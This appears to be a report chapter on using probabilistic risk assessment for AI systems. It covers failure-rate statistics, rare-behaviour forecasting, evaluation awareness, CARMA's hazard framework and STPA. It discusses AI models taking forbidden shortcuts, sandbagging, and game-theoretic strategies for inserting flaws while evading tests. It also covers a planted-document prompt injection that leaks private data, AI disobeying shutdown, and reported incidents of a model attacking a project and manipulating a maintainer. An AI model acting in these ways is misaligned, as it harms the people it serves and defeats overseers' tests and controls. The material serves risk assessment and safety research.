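Suppose stress doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis and a confusing set of alarms multiplies it by five. Together they raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.1, and the analyst enters 0.1 at that fork of the event tree. The analyst also adjusts for dependence, since an operator who has already made one mistake may be more likely to make another.

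The evidence for such numbers is mixed. The NRC has collected data from plant operations, simulators, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared the predictions of several methods with what happened in a control-room simulator. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the spread between calculated and observed results was a factor of nearly 1,000, and that the quality of an analysis depended heavily on the analyst. A second study for the NRC, in an American plant's simulator, largely agreed with the international one.

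PRA has therefore used human error probabilities for decades, although they are much less certain than pump data. AI systems are easier to test than control-room crews. However, findings about crews remain useful because next year's crews will make much the same mistakes as this year's, while a new AI model may need new starting probabilities and factors.

### Does software have a failure rate?

Engineers have also argued about whether ordinary software belongs in a PRA. A program doesn't wear out. If it has a fault, it fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault, and only then. Some engineers conclude that a program is either correct or faulty and that a failure rate makes no sense. Others reply that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so if one request in 10,000 triggers the fault, the program has a failure rate of about one in 10,000. PRA can use this rate, but it depends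 on what users request, so it can change even when the code stays the same.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even a single request has a failure rate in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

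### What a clean record shows

A tester who has seen no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of tests, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives nearly the same limit to someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

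Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes 3 million tests without a failure. To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, a standard associated with aircraft controls, a single copy would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. Developers can run many copies of an AI model at once, which helps if the task is short and a computer can score the result. It helps much less if each test takes a day and an expert has to check the result.

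The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 30 times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 3,000 runs contain little more information than 100 would, and the limit is closer to 3 percent than to 0.1 percent. Even with independent tests, the limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent if the scoring program misses half of the failures.

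### Rates too rare to observe

People send a deployed model far more requests than any tester can. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst responses to those requests from a small sample. They begin with each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. A request that got a safe answer in testing might still have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a thousand. The more requests people send, the higher the largest of these probabilities is likely to be.

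Their method assumes that the largest probability grows in a regular way. Suppose the worst request in a typical batch of 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a batch of 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. A tenfold larger batch has halved the number of zeros, from six to three. If the halving continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 32, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 6. In general, if one request in *n* has an elicitation probability above Q(*n*), then

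−log Q(*n*) = *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *c* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts this pattern for many distributions, though not for all.

They checked the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third were too low, which is dangerous because it underestimates the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

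Most of these trials measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because that is quick to compute. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

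Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repetition takes many answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original model's probability of a harmful answer is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about that size from 500 answers, while plain repetition needed 10 to 20 times as many.

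This requires access to the model's internal workings, and they tried it only on small models answering single questions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses the same problem for models that act as agents. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs no internal access. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would consume excessive computing resources, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts with another model, so the estimates apply only to that artificial mix. They allow a fair comparison between models, but a PRA needs the rate among real users.

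### Measuring what a system tends to do

For an agent, the probability that matters is often how likely it is to break a rule it could have followed. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service, and the shortcut was to take another team's credits without approval. They ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, and used a program to check what the model had done. In most versions, the rules forbade the shortcut.

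The models took shortcuts of this type in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, but the rate varied widely by model and task. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of the 86 cases. They took shortcuts in 17 percent of their runs, compared with about 2 percent for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent of the cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

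An assessor could use these results much as a human reliability analyst uses stress and time pressure. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 percent of ordinary tasks and 18 percent of tasks where the official route is blocked. The overall rate is 4 percent if one task in eight is blocked and 10 percent if half are. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises the usual reporting of a propensity as a simple average and proposes a mathematical model that could predict behaviour on new tasks. Its experiments cover traits such as risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge, so applying it to sabotage or deception would be a large extrapolation.

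### When real use differs from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, but small differences between them can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but the worst rewording, which meant much the same thing, had a 28 percent chance.

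The obvious remedy is to test the system on real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 types of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and later compared these rates with those after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI models.

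For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble in the past predicted it correctly in 7 of 13. Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. Its largest error was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies compared with a predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one.

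A factor of five would be respectable in a reactor PRA, where many component failure rates are less certain than that. But these misbehaviours are common enough to count. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and people may use a more capable model for things that no earlier conversation contains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when agents deal with other organisations' agents, their surroundings keep changing, so a propensity measured last month may be out of date. It concludes that the less a company knows about operating conditions, the more it has to rely on tests of what the agent *can* do.

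### A system that recognises tests

The reasoning so far also assumes that the system doesn't change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a system never misbehaves and a 10 percent chance that it misbehaves in 10 percent of real uses. In the second case, the system would recognise 99.9 percent of tests and behave well in those. In the rest, it would behave as it does in real use.

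The developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. A system of the bad type would misbehave in a given test with probability 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001, so it would pass all 3,000 with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.74. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is of the bad type:

(0.1 × 0.74) / (0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.076

The tests have reduced the developer's suspicion only from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. The expected failure rate in real use is 0.076 × 0.1, or 0.76 percent, which is more than seven times the 0.1 percent limit from the rule of three. That limit is correct for the failure rate in tests, which is at most 0.01 percent here, but the developer would be wrong to apply it to real use.

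The result depends heavily on how many tests the system recognises.

| Share of tests recognised | Expected failure rate in use after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to bring it down to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | 23 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 239 |
| 99% | 0.05% | about 2,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.76% | about 24,000 |
| 100% | 1% | no number is enough |

The estimate also depends on the developer's initial opinion. Somebody who began with a suspicion of 1 percent would end at 0.74 percent, with an expected failure rate of 0.07 percent. Both people saw the same 3,000 tests, but their estimates still differ by a factor of ten because the tests provided so little information.

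### Testing as a game

In the example, the system's rate of misbehaviour was fixed. Kovařík and colleagues argue that test design needs game theory if a system can choose its rate with the tests in mind. They imagine a company that will test a coding assistant 1,000 times, then use it 10,000 times if the tests reveal no deliberate security flaws. The company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it aims to insert such flaws.

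If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw in 1 percent of tasks regardless of the circumstances, a clean record would lower the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant always recognised a test, it would pass every time, and the odds would stay even.

The more interesting case is an assistant that can't tell tests from real use at all. It has to pick one rate, *p*, for both. If it gains only from inserting flaws after release, its best choice is the *p* that maximises

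(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p* × 10,000

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing the tests, and the rest is the number of flaws it expects to insert if it passes. The product is largest at *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 percent chance of passing and would insert about ten flaws if it passes. By Bayes' rule, a company that sees a clean record should still put the chance of misalignment at 27 percent. If the company doubled the number of tests, the assistant would halve its rate, so its chance of passing would stay at about 37 percent and it would then insert about five flaws instead of ten.

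Realistic tests therefore limit the damage even when they fail to expose the system, unless real use sometimes contains clues that it is real. Suppose the assistant sees unmistakable proof of real use in 1 percent of real tasks and never in a test. If it waits for that proof, it passes any number of tests and still has about 100 opportunities to misbehave in 10,000 uses. If instead the tests often contain clues that they are tests, the absence of clues suggests real use. The assistant may then take a chance, and more tests can catch it. Developers who want informative tests should therefore worry at least as much about features unique to real use as about signs that a test is artificial.

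Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations and warn against treating conclusions about a model as conclusions about reality. The results are sensitive to the models' assumptions. If tests and real use look identical, an assistant that valued a flawless task even a thousandth as much as a flaw would do best by never inserting a flaw. Nobody knows what values to enter for a real AI system, or whether its behaviour is consistent enough to be described by such values. The company might also overlook a flaw or mistake it for an honest error, in which case the assistant could prefer flaws of that sort. The game is more useful for checking an argument that a system is safe than for producing a failure probability.

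### How well do models recognise tests?

The 99.9 percent in the worked example is an assumption, but researchers have begun to measure how well models recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked whether each was a test. They report the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The study did not include Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

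Two of the experimenters' choices affected the scores. A question that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, which lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The AI system that produced a real-use transcript also mattered, because every model tended to judge Claude's transcripts as more likely to be real. Li and colleagues corrected for both. They treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly when asked.

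This level of recognition is well below 99.9 percent across a mixed collection of tests, though some tests are much easier to spot than others. If it stayed there, a few thousand tests would still provide a lot of information. But recognition has been rising from one generation to the next, and an average is a poor guide to the particular test on which a safety claim depends.

Evidence conflicts on whether models that recognise a test behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests under test and non-test conditions. It also cites a study in which models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. However, *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports earlier research in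 which awareness of a test caused models to take fewer covert actions. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Li and colleagues also list experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals of awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

These findings are compatible if the effect is large for some models and tests and close to zero for others. In that case, an assessor can't apply a general correction factor and has to measure the effect for the system being assessed. Kumarage and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by writing scenarios that require careful reasoning, on the theory that a model would struggle to keep up a deception while solving a difficult problem.

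### Deliberate underperformance

A system that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a standard multiple-choice exam and were then told to aim for a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at deliberately underperforming. The experiment shows that models can sandbag when told to, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

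Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory loss. On a four-option exam, someone who guesses at random will get about 25 of 100 questions right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, and suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks option A will score about 25 if the correct answers are evenly spread, the same as random guessing, so the test wouldn't detect the underperformance.

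Sandbagging may be harder on structured work such as programming than on multiple-choice exams. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* suggests that tests of such work may therefore be more reliable, since a model can plan in its reasoning to underperform and then fail to do so.

### What tests can still establish

A test gives the most robust evidence about ability when the system succeeds. A system that breaks into a simulated network has the skill to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. Kovařík and colleagues note that tests can therefore set a lower limit on ability, even for a strategic system that recognises every test. A failure to break in shows a lack of ability only if the system was trying and the testers gave it suitable tools and enough attempts.

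Misbehaviour in a test proves that the system can misbehave under those conditions. The rate of misbehaviour in tests is harder to interpret, because a model may behave worse when it takes its situation to be a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra may have done.

If an AI system passes every test, the results can put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real use, the scoring catches failures, and the system doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. These assumptions are most plausible for a narrow, high-volume job such as sorting invoices, where inputs change slowly and somebody can check a sample of the results. They are least plausible for an agent with broad permissions and long tasks, which may also fail in ways nobody thought to test.

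Developers can check the second assumption by continuing to count failures after release, as Williams and colleagues did. The fourth assumption is harder to check, because a strategic system may also behave well in real use as long as it expects someone to be counting its failures.

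## Can the ways an AI system might cause harm be listed in advance?

Testing can estimate the probability of a failure that somebody has thought of, but a PRA adds up only the scenarios on its list. Suppose an assessor lists 50 ways an AI system could cause a disaster and gives each a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. The total is about 1 in 200 a year. If the assessor missed a 51st way with a probability of 1 in 50 a year, the true risk is about five times the reported risk. More careful work on the 50 listed scenarios would not reveal the error.

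A partial list also distorts comparisons. Adding a scenario can only raise the total risk estimate, so a company that searches hard for hazards will report a higher risk than one that stops early, even if both use the same system.

Reactor engineers also faced this completeness problem, but they knew that a large release required molten fuel, and they could analyze a plant component by component. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes power grids in the same way, as generators, lines and transformers with failure rates that engineers know or can model. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. An AI system may also fail in a new way, for example by meeting its objective using a method its designers didn't foresee.

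In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast advanced AI with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to look for it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, some of the relevant events are missing from any list of possible harms, so an analyst cannot assign them probabilities.

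Kaplan and Garrick add a category for "other" scenarios, meaning those nobody has listed, but it doesn't help much with AI systems. The probability of that category is estimated from a system's operating record, and a developer may replace a model before its record is long enough to support an estimate.

### An index of hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a non-profit, accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. In their framework, PRA for AI, assessors instead sample hazards from an index. The researchers favour breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

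The index has four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning, managing its own data |
| Domain knowledge | Risky subjects it knows about | Cybersecurity, biology |
| Affordances | What its surroundings allow it to do | Access to tools, computing resources |
| Impact domains | Who or what could suffer | Privacy, public institutions, ecosystems |

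These categories divide into ten groups and then into about 60 "aspects". The workbook gives examples of individual hazards within the aspects but is not meant to list them all. The assessor has to add hazards relevant to the system, drawing on catalogues of cyberattack techniques, databases of AI incidents, experts and suggestions from language models.

Traditional PRA often starts from an event such as a broken pipe. CARMA's web guide, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests some equivalents for AI: a hostile user gets around the safeguards, further training changes the system's behaviour, the system gets an important fact wrong, or its abilities suddenly improve.

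To find such events, the assessor uses "bottleneck analysis", which takes each aspect in the index in turn and imagines it at the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same. For example, the assessor might ask what the model could do with its present knowledge if it had the widest access to tools it is ever likely to have.

The assessor also looks for harm from competence, when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and from incompetence, when it fails at something they do want. In one of the workbook's examples, a system combines knowledge from several fields to invent a scam, which thieves use to steal about $20 million. In another, a system misunderstands cause and effect and makes disastrous decisions at a nuclear power plant. Accuracy tests are good at finding incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause greater harm.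 The two can combine, as they did in July 2026, when Mythos 5 skilfully attacked a real software project while describing the people it targeted as simulated.

Finally, the assessor considers how aspects interact. A system that reasons well, knows a lot about cybersecurity and has privileged access to a network might plan an attack that would be impossible with only two of the three. The 60 aspects form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. Assessors work through pairs in the framework's deeper versions. For larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend relying on known threats and imagination, so searching the index still leaves most combinations unexamined.

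### From a planted document to a risk level

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the next stage with an AI assistant that searches a store of documents before it answers a question. The assistant can add outside documents to the store by itself. This capability starts what they call a risk pathway. It creates a hazard because somebody could plant a document containing false data or hidden instructions. The assistant adds the planted document to its store. During a later routine query, it retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. The pathway ends in an impact domain, which in this case is people's privacy and security.

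An assessor can trace this sequence forward from the capability, as in an event tree, or backward from the leak, as in a fault tree. Working backward would also reveal leaks that don't involve a planted document, such as the assistant sending a file to the wrong person by mistake.

The workbook also lists ways a harm can spread or grow between steps, such as correlation. If 1,000 companies use the same assistant and it reads the same web page at each of them, they could all leak data in the same week. The assessor would enter this as a separate scenario with its own severity.

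Next, the assessor estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it. Test results can serve as evidence. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, for example, the assessor would consider how closely their conditions matched the scenario before using that figure. Suppose a team makes these estimates for one company over one year:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before |
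|---|---|
| Somebody plants a document | 0.2 |
| The assistant adds it to its store | 0.5 |
| The assistant retrieves it and follows the instructions | 0.3 |
| The private data reaches the outsider | 0.5 |

The product is 0.015, or 1.5 percent. The framework requires only a likelihood band, and most bands cover a factor of ten. This scenario falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and it would stay there if the team's estimate were 2 or 8 percent.

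The lowest of the six severity bands starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths. A leak costing $20 million belongs in the lowest band. A table then converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The leak's risk level is 4.

Members of a team make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasons and may revise their figures, and the workbook then uses the highest remaining estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risks, so the result is deliberately pessimistic about the scenarios on the list, but this doesn't compensate for scenarios that are missing from it.

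The workbook's reference examples need correcting before anyone uses them to calibrate their judgment. One lists the chance of rolling a double six three times in a row as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but it is about 1 in 47,000. The severity table values a death at $10 million in its three lowest bands. At that rate, the fourth band would start at $400 billion, but the table has it starting at $40 billion.

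The workbook produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest level because an average would let many minor scenarios hide a serious one. However, the highest level doesn't show the scenarios' combined risk. Suppose an assessor finds 20 independent scenarios, each with a 1.5 percent chance of killing 1,000 people. Each one gets a risk level of 6, so the report card shows 6. The chance that at least one happens is 26 percent, which would rate a 7. To notice this, a reader would have to check a second output, which counts the scenarios in each combination of bands.

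### Deception as one more hazard

Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that an AI system may adapt while people are assessing it. They compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their list of hazards includes strategic deception, in which a system learns to conceal its abilities or intentions. They suggest that a company could track a model's ability to deceive and repeat the assessment if that ability suddenly increases.

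Once deception is listed, though, the assessor gives it a likelihood band, as for a planted document. The framework mentions techniques that might help, including diagrams of how a system makes decisions, but it has no standard procedure for predicting a system's behavior from its goals and what it has noticed. The probability of deception is therefore usually an expert's estimate, as the probabilities of terrorists' choices were in the DHS assessment.

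Deception can also undermine the evidence used to assess other scenarios. The framework lets assessors lower a scenario's estimated likelihood if tests show that the system lacks an ability the scenario requires. If the system deliberately underperformed in those tests, assessors would lower the estimate by mistake.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that their framework can't guarantee safety or fully deal with unknown unknowns, and that another team using it might not arrive at the same risk levels. They also worry that assessors will think mainly of hazards like its examples. This is hard to avoid, because the examples are meant to help assessors think of hazards. CARMA adds in *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* that fast progress in AI could quickly make an assessment out of date.

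Wisakanto and colleagues, using their own judgment, rate PRA high on coverage of threats to society and low on objectivity. Risk experts who reviewed the framework liked tracing pathways in both directions, but the paper includes no complete assessment of a real AI system. The team was still planning its case studies when the paper was published.

### Looking for unsafe control

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the view that accidents happen when the people and machines responsible for keeping a system within safe limits fail to do so, which can happen even if every component works as designed. STPA drops two main parts of PRA, the assumption that an accident starts with a broken component and the use of probabilities.

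The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can illustrate the four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as radiation deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a reactor core without enough water.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Operators control the emergency pumps, for instance, and instruments tell them about the water.
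3. They take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Switching off the emergency pumps while the core is losing water is an unsafe control action.
4. They ask why somebody might do that. One answer is that an instrument makes the operators think there is plenty of water.

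This happened at Three Mile Island. The sequence is easy to find in hindsight, but step 3 would have required analysts to ask about it even if they had no reason to expect a pump to fail.

STPA also lets a reviewer check whether the analysts have answered every question. A diagram with 24 commands, for instance, produces 96 questions. But the questions cover only what is in the diagram. A diagram based on the instructions for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, would have omitted the internet connection that the company's models found. A careful analyst might still have found the danger in step 4 by asking how the staff would know if the tests were not isolated from the internet.

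### STPA on an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied these steps to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might send confidential code to outsiders. The diagram includes employees and monitoring software as well as the agent. Mylius started with six possible losses and 18 hazards, then followed one of each and examined four unsafe control actions in detail.

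Mylius found technical, human and organisational causes. A safeguard might have a bug, with no check on whether it had worked. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve its work. The security team might notice a leak but delay shutting the agent down because managers want the research finished or the team lacks the authority to insist. Of these problems, a component-by-component analysis would normally look only for faults like the bug.

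Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is a comparison with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that other researchers had sketched for the same agent. STPA found several causes that a fuller version of the safety case should address. But the researchers hadn't intended their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

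More practical evidence comes from outside AI. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that the method can be worth the time it takes, although no second team tried a different method for comparison. John Thomas, who co-wrote Google's account of the trial, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

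The usual objections are that STPA takes a lot of work and depends on the analysts' judgment. Mylius replies that a company can start with the losses that worry it most, and that data on catastrophic AI risks are too sparse for numerical estimates to be much more objective. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out probabilities while searching for hazards. But a company that finds 200 unsafe control actions still has to decide which to fix first, and STPA doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

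The choice of losses in step 1 also limits what analysts can find. All six of Mylius's losses would fall on the AI company, for example through theft of its code or damage to its reputation, though Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to others. An analyst of the July 2026 test who considered only losses to the organisation running it could have answered every question and still missed the danger to outsiders.

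### Prompts for loss of control

STPA's four questions are the same for a pump and an AI agent, so analysts have to supply their own knowledge of how AI systems go wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tried to provide some of that knowledge in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA). They focused on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

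They began with a simple loop in which a person gives commands to a process that contains an AI system, and sensors report back. For each part of the loop, they asked how an advanced AI system might cause it to fail, and recorded the answers in a table. In one entry, the person tries to shut the system down, but the system has different goals from the ones its designers intended and obeys only commands that don't interfere with its own goals. In other cases, regulation may lag behind the technology, leaving the operator with no clear safety limits to enforce. A company may become too dependent on a system to turn it off, or the system may act faster than people can respond.

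An engineer can use the table as a set of prompts in step 4. It is a useful addition because it reminds the engineer to look for disobedience when checking any command. It doesn't include estimates of how likely disobedience is.

Barrett and colleagues consider only one type of loop, and only while the system is operating. They leave out systems with several interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and systems with no single controller. The July 2026 test showed that interaction between agents already matters.

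They cite Leveson's work as showing that, in systems without AI, STPA has found hazards that other common methods missed. They didn't compare their own approach with any alternative, and they say they know of no technique that can guarantee a complete list.

### Disaster stories for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want to make imagining disasters a regular job, and to have insurers estimate how likely and costly each one would be. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing new scenarios moves events from the third group to the second. They aim to counter what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

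Their model comes from insurance. Catastrophes occur at random, and each has a loss that is also random. If *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from the *i*th, the total loss is

X(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(t)

The expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each. An invented example shows what happens when an analyst knows about only some of the possible catastrophes.

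| Type of catastrophe | Frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has happened before | 1 in 50 years | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Imagined, but has never happened | 1 in 200 years | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Not yet imagined | 1 in 1,000 years | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

An analyst who relies only on history would report an expected loss of $0.2 billion a year. One who also considers imagined events would report $1.2 billion. The true figure is $2.2 billion, so even the second analyst would leave out almost half of it, and neither could tell how much was missing.

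In the proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to a group of underwriters. They estimate the catastrophe's probability and the losses it would cause, and also update their estimates in light of real events. The agency combines the results into a new estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and repeats the process with another story. The agency could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government.

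Carpenter and colleagues think the writers and underwriters should work independently. They also expect the process to limit alarm, since underwriters who examined an implausible story in detail would give it a low probability.

Their precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme. It asked insurers to estimate the cost of damaged property, lost business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time and the wind. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers could look up which buildings and employees they covered in the area.

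The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating losses, but it didn't estimate the probability of the attack. It produced what terrorism analysts call a conditional risk, meaning the losses if the attack happens. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask underwriters for the probability, and estimating attack probabilities caused most of the problems in the bioterrorism assessment.

Detail makes that number harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb on exactly that corner at exactly that time is close to zero. To get a useful figure, the underwriters would have to decide which other attacks count as the same event, for example any radioactive bomb in Atlanta or any in a large American city. That choice could change their answer by a factor of 100. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a story's detail is needed to judge its frequency and severity.

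Publishing the results also raises the problem Brown and Cox described, because an attacker could see which scenarios the underwriters considered unlikely. An agency could keep scenarios about human attackers secret, but outsiders would then be less able to notice what it had missed.

The proposal is so far a theoretical model. It performs better than an analyst who relies only on the historical record, provided that certain assumptions about costs hold. It also assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that the written stories contain everything an underwriter needs. That comparison sets a low standard, because AI developers already test for disasters that have never happened. The model can't show whether paid writers and underwriters would think of more disasters than those developers do. Carpenter and colleagues say that their approach can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

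### Has any method found more?

STPA has the best record, but the evidence for it comes mainly from systems without AI. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle how well any of these methods works on AI systems. In that experiment, several teams would analyze the same system for the same amount of time, each using a different method, and their lists would be compared with each other and with later incidents.

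The incidents of 2026 allow a rough check of this kind. In June 2025, Mylius listed the possibility that an AI agent would persuade a human reviewer to approve its work. About a year later, Mythos 5 tried this on a software maintainer, using supporters it had invented. The match is only partial, because the maintainer refused and worked outside the organisation running the test. The match is also weak evidence for STPA, since researchers had worried about manipulative AI for years and might have listed the same danger without a diagram.

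Comparing lists could also give a rough idea of how many hazards both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and a second team, working separately, lists 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, its 50 are half the total, so there are about 100. The two teams have listed 70 different hazards, so about 30 are missing.

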